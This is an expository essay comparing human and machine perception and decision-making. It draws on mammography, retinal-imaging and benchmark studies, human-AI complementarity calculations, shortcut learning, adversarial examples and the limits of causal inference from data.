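Software that sharpens a blurred photograph of a number plate illustrates the rule. If two different plates would have produced exactly the same blur, sharpening the photograph cannot show which one it was, however crisp the characters become. Software that has learned what plates usually look like can guess better, but it then relies on knowledge from outside the photograph. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) therefore limits the rule to cases without additional sources of information.

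REDMOD's higher sensitivity may come partly from a lower threshold for flagging cancer, which would also cause more false alarms. If it is also better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, it must be using information in the scans that the radiologists didn't use. Doctors would need another source, such as a blood test, for information the scans don't contain.

The inequality describes an ideal user, but real users can gain a great deal from processing. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. Decrypting it adds no information in the formal sense, but it lets a person read the message. Turgeman and Tirer proved a similar result for a classifier that learns to sort noisy data into two groups. For any finite number of training examples, some processing step beforehand will lower its error rate. So a program that highlights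 a suspicious patch on a scan can help a radiologist, even though the highlighting adds nothing to what the scan recorded.

### A machine that is right more often, and a human who may still help

Suppose danger and safety are equally likely. A machine reads the situation correctly 90% of the time and a human 80% of the time, whether or not there is danger. A missed danger does 5 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. If p is the chance of danger, failing to act does 5p units of harm on average, and acting does 1 − p. Acting is therefore better when 5p > 1 − p, or p > 1/6.

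Take the machine alone. When it reads "danger", the chance of danger is 90%, so one acts. When it reads "safe", the chance is 10%, which is below 1/6, so one doesn't. The average cost per case is

0.5 × 0.1 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.30.

Whether the human can reduce this cost depends on where the human's errors come from. Suppose first that the human only repeats the machine's reading, but reverses it one time in eight. This human is right 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 80% of the time, as required. But the human's reading adds no information once we know the machine's. If the machine reads "safe" and the human reads "danger", the chance of danger is still 10%, so there is no reason to change the decision and the cost stays at 0.30. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) call such observations redundant.

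Now suppose that the human looks at the situation separately and makes errors that are independent of the machine's. There are four possible pairs of readings:

| Machine | Human | Probability of this pair with danger | Probability of this pair with safety | Chance of danger, given the pair | Best choice | Contribution to average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| danger | danger | 0.36 | 0.01 | 97% | act | 0.01 |
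| danger | safe | 0.09 | 0.04 | 69% | act | 0.04 |
| safe | danger | 0.04 | 0.09 | 31% | act | 0.09 |
| safe | safe | 0.01 | 0.36 | 3% | don't act | 0.05 |

The total is 0.19, down from 0.30. The whole reduction comes from cases in which the machine reads "safe" and the human reads "danger". The machine is more likely to be right in these cases, but the chance of danger is still 31%, well above 1/6, so it's best to act.

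The machine alone is right in 90% of cases and the combined procedure in 85%, so judging by accuracy would favor the machine alone. But the combined procedure is better, because it avoids a few serious misses in exchange for a larger number of minor false alarms.

The human's reading would also look worthless if tested alone. With only that reading, the chance of danger would be 80% or 20%. Both are above the 1/6 threshold for acting, so one would act every time, at a loss of 0.50, just as one would with no information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the value of a signal on its own from its marginal value, which is what it adds to the information someone already has. Here the human's reading is worth 0 on its own and 0.11 when added to the machine's. The paper describes a medical version, in which a disease is so rare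 that neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI's is strong enough to justify treatment, but the two together are.

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold becomes 1/2. In the table, the chance of danger is above 1/2 whenever the machine reads "danger" and below it whenever the machine reads "safe", so even the independent human changes no decision. An independent human would have to be right more than 90% of the time to make a difference. When a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, an accuracy of about 65% is enough. For the human in the example, who is right 80% of the time, the reading is useful when a miss is between 2.25 and 36 times as bad as a false alarm. Beyond 36 times, it's best to act whatever the two readings are.

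Whether to consult the human depends on whether the human still sees something the machine misses and how harmful each kind of error is, not on the figures of 90% and 80% alone. In the aneurysm test at Northwell Health, for example, the 30 aneurysms that only the radiologists found are better evidence that they still contributed than either side's overall score.

### Finding out what the human adds

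The redundant human and the independent human have identical sensitivity, specificity and ROC curves. Blackwell's theorem ranks the machine above both, because it compares using one signal alone with using the other alone. *Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) extends the theorem to people who may also have other sources of information. For the machine's signal to be at least as valuable as the human's to all of them, each of the machine's readings must either reveal the true state or be detailed enough to show what the human's reading was. This test is much harder to pass than Blackwell's, and a machine can fail it while outperforming the human on every ROC measure.

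A manager who mistakes a redundant human for an independent one can make worse decisions. Suppose the manager acts whenever either reading is "danger", which is the right rule for independent errors, but the human is only repeating the machine's reading with mistakes. The average cost rises from 0.30 to 0.325, so the manager would do better to ignore the human. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. The reverse can also happen, when a doctor counts an AI's recommendation as new evidence even though the AI based it on test results the doctor has already considered.

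The example also assumes that each reading is just "danger" or "safe". If an observer can indicate how sure it is, accuracy becomes an even poorer guide. Suppose a person is right 75% of the time. One machine is right 85% of the time but gives no sign of when it might be wrong, so the person does best by always following it. Another machine is right only 80% of the time, but it marks half its answers as certain and is always right about those. It is right about 60% of the rest. A person who follows this machine when it is certain and otherwise uses their own judgment will be right 87.5% of the time. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, derive general conditions under which the less accurate machine is more helpful. In their experiment, 110 people judged which colour was most common among moving dots, and did better with a machine whose confidence more sharply separated its right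 answers from its wrong ones.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure what a human adds to a particular machine. Using past cases with known outcomes, researchers fit one statistical model that predicts the outcome from the machine's output alone, and another that also uses the human's decisions. They then work out the best choice under each model, given how harmful each kind of error is, and compare the results. The difference estimates the most that the human's judgment could add, which may be more than a real team would achieve. If a human would notice a kind of danger that has never occurred in the past cases, the estimate will not include that ability.

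## Where machine perception beats human perception, and where it fails

Step 2 of the argument is a forecast that machines will perceive better than humans in most domains that matter. Researchers have tested parts of this forecast by giving machines and people the same task and comparing their errors. In some tests, machines read familiar kinds of images about as well as experts, or better. In others, they find facts in an image that experts can't see at all. But general-purpose AI models still fail at some visual tasks that almost any adult can do.

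### Two ways to compare a program with a radiologist

Some of the most thorough comparisons of human and machine perception come from breast cancer screening, where researchers compare radiologists and programs on the same mammograms (X-rays of the breast). In a reader study, radiologists read a set of mammograms assembled for the experiment, usually with far more cancers than they would see in a normal week's work. In a cohort study, researchers run the program on every mammogram from a real screening service and compare its answers with the decisions radiologists made at the time.

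Comparisons of programs with radiologists give different results depending on the study design. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, summarise a review of sixteen studies. In reader studies, the programs had a pooled area under the ROC curve of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for the radiologists. In cohorts of consecutive patients, the two did about equally well. In a German study of more than a million mammograms, a program with an area under the curve of 0.95 was less accurate than radiologists working without it.

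Programs do about as well on specially assembled sets of mammograms as on those of consecutive patients. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled results from 14 studies covering 1.2 million examinations. The programs' area under the ROC curve was 0.891 on sets enriched with cancers and 0.889 on consecutive patients. Radiologists, however, may do worse in experiments than at work, because no patient depends on the answer and they may lack the earlier mammograms that a clinic would supply. Only three of the 14 studies gave an area for radiologists on the same mammograms. The program scored higher in a reader study with 101 radiologists (0.84 to 0.81) and in a Korean cohort (0.80 to 0.74), but lower in another cohort (0.83 to 0.93).

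Cohort studies have their own bias, because the radiologists' decisions helped determine which cancers were found. *Screen-detected* cancers are those the screening service caught, and *interval* cancers are those that appeared after it had reported a clear result. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* covers 249,402 Danish screenings. The researchers set the program's cut-off so that its specificity matched that of the first radiologist to read each mammogram. The program then found 1,156 screen-detected cancers and the first readers found 1,252, but the program found 117 interval cancers and the first readers found 39. Either count alone would be misleading, because the totals were nearly equal, at 1,273 for the program and 1,291 for the first readers, or about 63% of all the cancers for each. The program and the first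 readers found partly different cancers, so each could help catch some that the other missed.

A large British study favours the program more clearly. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google program on mammograms from 115,973 women and followed their records for 39 months. The program flagged 54.1% of the cancers found in that time, with a specificity of 94.3%, while the first radiologist flagged 43.7%, with a specificity of 95.2%. For every 1,000 women, the program caught about two more cancers and recalled about ten more women for further tests. A lower cut-off could explain part of that difference. At women's first screenings, however, the program recalled fewer women than the radiologists did (7.1% against 11.8%) and found at least as many cancers, which a lower cut-off would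 not explain.

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) suggest that programs working alone may have reached a plateau. They ran an old and a new version of one commercial program on 117,709 Norwegian examinations, and the area under the curve rose from 0.908 to 0.928. Two other commercial programs had scored 0.928 and 0.921 on Norwegian screening data, and a program developed on that data had scored 0.925.

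The study's own figures show where such a plateau might come from. The examinations included 737 screen-detected and 200 interval cancers, and the area for all 937 is, to a close approximation, the average of the areas for the two groups, weighted by their size. On screen-detected cancers alone, the new version scored 0.976. If *a* is its area for interval cancers, then

(737 × 0.976 + 200 × *a*) / 937 = 0.928, so *a* ≈ 0.75.

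The same calculation for the old version gives about 0.76. All the improvement therefore came from cancers that radiologists were already catching. If the program became perfect on those and did no better on interval cancers, its overall area under the curve would reach only about 0.95. Some interval cancers probably left no trace on the mammogram.

A single average is also a poor guide to how a program will do in a particular hospital. Ciurescu and colleagues estimate that the area under the curve in a new screening service could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. They found no measurable improvement between 2019 and 2025. The programs missed about one cancer in four at the cut-offs the researchers had chosen.

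### What experts cannot see in their own images

Ophthalmologists photograph the retina, at the back of the eye, to look for disease. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that they can't tell a patient's sex from these photographs any better than by chance, but in 2017 a Google team found that a program could.

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. A neural network is a program with millions of adjustable numbers, and training changes them little by little to reduce its errors on examples with known answers. They tested the networks on 12,026 British and 999 American patients. The area under the curve for sex was 0.97 in both groups. In the British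 group, the age estimates were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 for guessing the average age for everyone. The networks did less well on smoking, with an area of 0.71, and on average blood sugar, where their estimates were barely better than guessing the mean.

The team also trained a network to predict heart attacks, strokes and similar events over the next five years. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for SCORE, a standard European risk calculator that uses facts such as blood pressure and cholesterol. Both figures are uncertain because the test group had only 150 events.

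Age alone predicted the events with an area under the curve of 0.66, and the network can estimate age from the photograph. The network may have been largely estimating facts already in the patient's file, which would make its predictions mostly redundant for a doctor. They would be more useful when part of the file is missing. In one American registry, fewer than 30% of patients had all the data that a risk calculator needs.

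Later work has confirmed that a retina carries information about sex, though usually with lower scores. In the 2020 letter *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the 0.97. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a later network that reached 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans of the retina. For *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, clinicians trained a program without writing any code. It was right on 86.5% of photographs from the same source as its training data and on 78.6% of 252 photographs from a specialist eye clinic. Among the clinic photographs where disease affected the fovea, the spot that gives the sharpest vision, it was right on only 69.4%.

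Researchers only partly know what the networks respond to. Poplin and colleagues mapped the regions that most influenced each answer, and the maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But these maps show only where the evidence is, not what it is. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, used similar maps to identify possible differences between men's and women's eyes, made a shortlist using 100 photographs, and tested it on 400 others. In men, the area around the optic disc was slightly darker and the blood vessels had more branches.

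These differences are small. The largest, in the number of points where vessels meet, was 0.3 standard deviations. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would have more such points than a randomly chosen woman only about 58% of the time. Even if all five confirmed differences were independent, combining them would give an area under the ROC curve of only about 0.65. Another team combined many hand-measured features and classified 77.9% of eyes correctly, but Delavari and colleagues warn that the team tested about 40 features without correcting for chance findings. Much of what the best networks use is therefore still unidentified.

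*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), by Judy Gichoya and colleagues, showed that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.91 to 0.99, though radiologists know of no way to see it. The team tested obvious explanations such as body-mass index, which predicted race with an area of only 0.55. The networks still succeeded when the researchers filtered the images so heavily that a person could no longer recognise them as X-rays. Later work traced part of the effect to how technicians take and process the images, which can differ between groups of patients. The danger is that race could influence the answers of a program built to find disease, and nobody looking at the same image would notice.

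### Signals outside the human senses

Radar, lidar and hyperspectral cameras collect information that human eyes cannot. A typical car radar sends out radio waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so they pass through fog that scatters visible light. If an object is moving, its echo returns at a slightly different frequency, which gives its speed directly, whereas a driver has to judge speed from changes in the object's apparent size and position.

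Radar's advantage in fog comes with a loss of detail. By the diffraction formula, an antenna 10 centimetres wide can't separate two objects 50 metres away unless they are at least about 2.4 metres apart. The limit for a human eye at that distance is about a centimetre. A radar may therefore detect something ahead in the fog without distinguishing a pedestrian from the parked car beside them.

Lidar measures distance by timing pulses of laser light. A timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres, whereas a person who compares the views from two eyes may be wrong by a few metres at a distance of 50 metres. But fog scatters the light from most lidars as it does visible light, because their wavelengths are only slightly beyond the visible range. Developers of driverless cars often combine lidar with cameras because the two fail in different conditions.

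A hyperspectral camera splits the light from each point into perhaps a hundred narrow wavelength bands. The human eye reduces the same light to the responses of three kinds of cone, so very different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical. A leaf and a patch of green paint may match perfectly to the eye, but the leaf reflects far more light just beyond the red end of the visible range. The camera's full set of measurements is enough to calculate roughly how the cones would have responded, so for the colour of a single point, what a person sees is close to a garbling of what the camera records.

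That is as close as real sensors come to passing Blackwell's test, and noise can still make them fail. An ordinary sensor that counts 10,000 photons together has an error of about 1%, but a camera that divides them among 100 bands has an error of about 10% in each. Larger pixels or longer exposures can compensate, but larger pixels blur fine detail and longer exposures blur fast movement.

These instruments support step 2 less than their range suggests, because people can read them too. A ship's officer watching a radar screen sees the same echoes a program would receive. A program gains an advantage when there is too much for a person to look at. A lidar can return a million points a second, while a person's deliberate judgments use only tens of bits a second, so the points must be reduced to a few objects before a person can use them.

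### Easy questions that AI models get wrong

The programs that read mammograms and retinas are narrow. Multimodal models, which take both images and text and answer questions about the images, are a better test of whether machines can see in general. In 2016 people were well ahead. Fortune reported on an experiment in which 14,000 people identified tiny or blurred fragments of pictures, such as the nose of a fly. In one test, computers' recognition rates were up to ten times worse than people's.

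In November 2026, a team led by ByteDance researchers published a harder version of that challenge, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote 2,876 questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold or where a tangled line leads. They kept a question only if three ordinary people, working separately, all answered it correctly. They also removed questions that a model could answer without the picture or that models already answered reliably.

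The human score on this test is 100% by design. The best of eight models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65.6%, even though a question counted as solved if any of three attempts was right. No model scored above 27.5% on counting.

The wrong answers have some recognisable patterns. In one cartoon, a jagged speech bubble contains the letters "cirto", but all four of the models examined for this analysis read "grito", Spanish for "shout", which is the word one would expect there. When asked how many rings in a picture had exactly the same colour as a marked one, the models gave answers from 16 to 171. The correct number was 106, and GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 on its three attempts. In another picture, the models identified a panda hidden among zigzag stripes as a cat, a tiger or a fox. Su and colleagues caution that such examples don't establish what went wrong inside the models, or how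 often.

The scores also don't measure how often these models make mistakes in everyday use, because the team deliberately collected questions that are easy for people and hard for models. One could as easily build a test from retinal photographs on which ophthalmologists would have to guess and a program would score over 80%. People could also zoom in on the pictures, while some of the models received resized copies. Still, the test shows that a model can be good enough for university mathematics without having mastered ordinary sight.

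Small mistakes can also matter more than an average score implies. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026) gives the example of a single wrong digit in a financial table. The error would barely lower a score based on how much of the description is correct, but a person relying on the table would consider the whole reading a failure.

Some gaps between people and machines close very fast. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, while the leading models scored under 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% in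 November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

GPT-6 Astra scored much higher, 99.9%, with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves, which suggests that it had been limited mostly by memory. The games test reasoning more than sight, since their screens are simple coloured grids that a program can receive as numbers. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and kept track of the game in its own shorthand.

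Two of OpenAI's models have scores on both tests, so we can compare how much each ability improved. The Decoder reports the older model's score on ARC-AGI-3.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| HumanSightBench, all questions | 37.2% | 65.6% |
| – following a line | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| – recognising grids | 54.3% | 92.6% |
| – reading the content of text | 16.8% | 45.3% |
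| – visual reasoning | 40.6% | 50.0% |
| – counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |

Following a line was one of the older model's weaker skills but one of the newer model's strongest, while both models were poor at counting. Nobody could have predicted the newer model's results from the older model's.

### Why a good test score may not last

A program can do well in a test and then fail at the same task in use. One cause is shortcut learning. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes shortcuts as errors in which a program predicts accurately from features that have little to do with what it is supposed to learn.

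In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Training rewards any feature that helps to predict the answer, and the hospital was a strong clue because about 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. Networks could identify an X-ray's hospital more than 99.9% of the time, partly from details such as the metal markers that technicians place in the picture. A program that used only the hospital to predict pneumonia would have had an area under the curve of 0.86. The network scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.82 on X-rays from a third, where that clue didn't help.

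Developers can guard against shortcuts by balancing the training data, covering up suspicious markings and testing the program on images from hospitals that supplied no training data. The last is the most dependable because it can expose a shortcut nobody has thought of, whereas the other two work only if somebody has guessed what the shortcut is. Ratti points out that guessing is difficult when what a program uses doesn't correspond to any human concept, and the X-ray findings on race show how much an image can contain without anyone suspecting it.

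Adversarial examples are images that somebody has altered slightly in order to fool a program. To see how they work, imagine a simple program that multiplies each of an image's *n* values by a weight *w*, adds up the results and reports "cat" if the total is high enough. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every value by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every shift then pushes the total the same way, and it changes by

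ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

A small colour photograph has about 150,000 values. A simple program might multiply each value by a weight of either 0.01 or -0.01 and add the results. If someone moves every value by one step on a scale with 255 steps, each in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by about 5.9. Random noise of the same strength would typically change it by only about 0.015, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. So a program can cope well with ordinary noise and still fail when someone chooses the noise deliberately. Neural networks are more complicated, but many of them respond to small changes in roughly the same way.

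Ian Goodfellow and colleagues tried such an attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). In their best-known example, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change too faint to see, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. In a separate test, a network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits after larger changes that were visible but left the digits legible.

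The main remedy is to include attacked images in the training data. For the digits, this cut the error rate to 17.9%. It has worked less well on photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported a network that classified about 74% of small photographs correctly under a standard set of attacks, and estimated that people would manage about 90%. They calculated that closing the gap with larger networks and more data alone would be impractical. The weakness matters more for customs scanners, which smugglers gain from fooling, than for mammograms, which patients have no reason to tamper with.

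Distribution shift, a difference between the data used to set up a system and the data it later receives, can happen without an attacker. Kelly and colleagues encountered it when they ran their mammography program in the background at 12 London screening sites, where it did not affect care. They had set the program's cut-off using mammograms from about 2016 but were now running it on mammograms from 2023. In the first weeks, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first radiologists to read the mammograms recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. New equipment may have contributed, since in the earlier data the program had recalled 10.9% of women scanned with a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned with an older model from the same manufacturer.

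The program could still tell cancers from healthy tissue equally well, with an area under the curve of 0.98 in both periods. Only its scores had drifted relative to the cut-off. Raising the cut-off lowered the recall rates to 6.7% and 10%, still above the radiologists' rates.

They noticed the problem after about two weeks because a rise in recalls is easy to see. A shift in the other direction would be much harder to notice. The program would recall fewer women, which might look like an improvement, and the cancers it missed could take up to three years to appear. Screening found only 73 cancers among the 9,266 women in the London study, so even a serious loss of sensitivity could look like chance for months. Hospitals that monitor a program can adjust its cut-off to correct a shift, but only if they detect it.

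### Does success in one domain predict success in the next?

Programs have matched or beaten experts most convincingly where the signal has a standard form, the question stays the same and thousands of past cases have known answers. Reading mammograms and retinal photographs meets all these conditions, but success there is weak evidence about tasks that don't. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) calls the overall pattern a jagged frontier and cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Loading a dishwasher takes more than perception, but the robot must also recognise a greasy glass behind a pan in a kitchen it has never seen.

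Even within a single domain, a program's good results don't always carry over to other tasks, sites or equipment. The CT program that outscored radiologists overall failed on urinary stones. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, one mammography program's sensitivity ranged from 76.9% to 85.7%, depending on the site and equipment. So step 2 is currently false if "most domains" means that machines see better in general.

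It could still be right as a forecast, and lists of things that only people can do have become outdated before. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues listed reasoning about new problems as a lasting human advantage, partly because models had scored under 5% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle test, when it appeared in 2025. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on that test.

The speed of progress also differs between domains. Models went from under 1% to 70% on ARC-AGI-3 in eight months, while the measured accuracy of mammography programs didn't improve in six years. The data-processing inequality suggests a reason. Everything a player needs to solve an ARC game eventually appears on the screen, so better processing can keep raising the score up to 100%. But a mammogram may contain no sign of a cancer that appears two years later, in which case better processing can't help.

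By this reasoning, the human lead in counting probably won't last. Three people found the right answer in each of those pictures, so the information is there, and developers can work on a model's failure to extract it. Interval cancers, by contrast, may need a different kind of scan. Forecasting is hardest where nobody records the right answer. A teacher may sense that a child is unhappy at home, but if nobody ever finds out whether the teacher was right, developers have nothing to train a program on and no way to show that it perceives better.

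## What better perception leaves undecided

Blackwell's theorem comes close to proving step 3, that whoever perceives better decides better. But it applies only to a decision-maker who knows how each action would turn out in each situation and how good each result would be. A doctor can read a scan perfectly and still be wrong about what an operation will do for the patient or what the patient wants.

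### One operation, three questions

A decision combines beliefs about the present, beliefs about what each action would cause, and a ranking of the possible outcomes. In symbols, a decision-maker who has received a signal m should choose the action a with the highest value of

Σₛ P(s | m) × Σₒ P(o | s, a) × u(o),

where s is a possible state of the world, o a possible outcome and u(o) a number for how good that outcome is. Perception supplies P(s | m) directly. It helps with P(o | s, a), because people learn what actions cause partly by watching what followed earlier ones. It doesn't settle u.

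Suppose a scan shows a cyst, a pocket of fluid, in the pancreas of a 74-year-old woman. Some cysts of this kind are cancerous and most are harmless. Her doctors can remove part of the pancreas, or they can leave it alone and scan her again every few months. A program puts the chance of cancer at 20%. The survival figures here are invented for illustration:

| | Alive after five years with surgery | Alive after five years with monitoring |
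|---|---|---|
| Cyst is cancerous (20%) | 50% | 10% |
| Cyst is harmless (80%) | 90% | 95% |
| Overall | 82% | 78% |

Surgery raises her chance of survival by four percentage points. Better perception would raise it further. If a program could identify cancerous cysts perfectly, surgeons could operate only on those, and 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 95% = 86% of such patients would survive.

The 50% in the table is a belief about what surgery causes, so a sharper picture of the cyst wouldn't correct it if it were wrong. If the figure comes from patients who were fitter than she is, her own chance with a cancerous cyst might be only 25%. The overall figure for surgery would then drop to 77%, and monitoring would be the better choice.

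Two patients could agree on every number in the table and still choose differently, because they rank the outcomes differently. The operation means months of recovery and can leave a patient with diabetes. One woman would accept that to raise her chance of being alive in five years by four percentage points, while another would rather have a good summer with her grandchildren.

### Formulas against experts

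The best evidence for step 3 is older than modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways to make a prediction from facts about a person. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe the clinical way as informal human judgment, sometimes after discussion with colleagues, and the mechanical way as a fixed procedure, such as an equation. Both can start from the same facts, including test results, life history and an interviewer's ratings.

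*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with mechanical ones on questions of human health and behaviour. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, records that the experts did better in no more than 5%, which leaves many studies in which the two methods were about equal.

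A likely reason is that formulas are consistent. Suppose a formula weights the facts in the best way, and its predictions correlate 0.5 with outcomes (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A doctor aims for the same weighting but gets tired or overreacts to the last case. If the doctor's lapses are random and the resulting judgments correlate 0.8 with the formula's predictions, the judgments correlate 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 with outcomes. They are then the formula's predictions with random noise added, so by Blackwell's theorem the formula is at least as good for every purpose.

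Müller, Kessler and colleagues (2021), in *Data in context*, summarise an analysis by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein of where people fall furthest behind formulas. Some situations are so noisy or complex that people can't detect the weak regularities in them. Others are almost entirely predictable, and people do worse because their attention occasionally lapses. But a formula can use only the data it is given. Müller and colleagues point out that in some factories, operators can perceive conditions that no instrument measures.

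This research strongly supports step 3 as far as prediction goes, but an accurate prediction can be a bad guide to action. Suppose a hospital sends every pneumonia patient who also has asthma to intensive care, where nearly all of them recover. A formula fitted to the hospital's records will link asthma to low risk, and its predictions will be accurate as long as the hospital keeps treating these patients the same way. A manager who used it to choose which patients could go home would send away the people who most needed treatment.

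### Outcomes nobody sees

When a patient has surgery, no one can observe what would have happened if she had been monitored instead. Dominitz and Manski (2025) base an argument on this gap in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. Every data set lacks the outcomes of actions that people didn't take, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't supply them. Filling the gap requires either a different kind of data or an assumption.

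The two economists begin by asking what the data show if one assumes nothing at all about the missing outcomes. Take 1,000 earlier patients whose scans gave the same 20% reading as the woman's. Surgeons operated on 300 of them, and 246 (82%) were alive after five years. Doctors monitored the other 700, and 546 (78%) were alive. How many would have survived if all 1,000 had had surgery? The 700 monitored patients might all have died under the knife, or all have lived, so the survival rate could be anything from

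246 / 1,000 = 24.6% to (246 + 700) / 1,000 = 94.6%.

For monitoring, the same reasoning gives a range from 54.6% to 84.6%. The width of each range is the share of patients who did not get that treatment. Because the ranges overlap, the records don't show which treatment is better. A million records in the same proportions would give the same ranges.

The usual way out is to assume that the outcomes are missing at random. Here that means that the two groups would have done equally well if they had received the same treatment, in which case surgery wins by 82% to 78%. A more cautious doctor might assume only that the groups would have differed by at most d percentage points. Surgery for everyone then gives 82 ± 0.7d and monitoring for everyone 78 ± 0.3d. Surgery is certain to be better only if

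82 − 0.7d > 78 + 0.3d, that is, d < 4.

Surgeons who prefer to operate on fit patients could easily produce a larger difference than that, and the survival records wouldn't reveal it.

Opinion polls have the same problem in an extreme form. Dominitz and Manski use a May 2024 poll in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had responded. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't respond, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

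According to Dominitz and Manski, machine-learning researchers mostly rely on the missing-at-random assumption, as statisticians long have. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current kinds of AI will find more believable assumptions than people do, though they accept that a future AI might find an approach nobody can now imagine. Human doctors can't see how a treatment they didn't give would have turned out either, so the argument gives no reason to prefer their judgment to a machine's, but it does show that perceiving more doesn't necessarily mean knowing more about what to do.

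A machine could repair that link by running experiments. In an ideal randomised trial, chance determines who gets which treatment, so the groups differ only by luck. Dominitz and Manski accept the missing-at-random assumption without reservation for such trials. Trials are easy to run where results come quickly, and websites run them constantly by showing different pages to different visitors.

Researchers can also experiment in artificial worlds. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute does this with the strategy game Freeciv. Its researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and compare the outcomes. This lets them test whether an AI can tell what causes an event from what merely predicts it. For example, a bad economy might help the Democrats win an election and then continue for another year. Their victory would then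 be evidence of a bad economy the following year without having caused it. About a year before the post, the institute had found that AIs did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary forecasting questions.

Outside games, experiments run into the same difficulty. If a fifth of the patients in each arm of a cyst trial stopped answering the doctors' letters, each survival rate would be uncertain by up to 20 points, five times the difference the trial is meant to measure. The trial would also take at least five years. Decisions about war can't be tested this way at all, because nobody can start the same war twice. Running an experiment also involves making decisions, since a machine can't assign treatments at random until somebody lets it assign treatments. It would therefore need some authority before it gained the knowledge, whereas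 in steps 3 and 4 the knowledge comes first.

### How much room is left above trained people

Chance limits even a forecaster who understands the causes. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For events that each have a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% scores

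0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

on average. One who says 60% scores 0.22. Perfect knowledge of the odds would improve that second forecaster's score by only 0.01.

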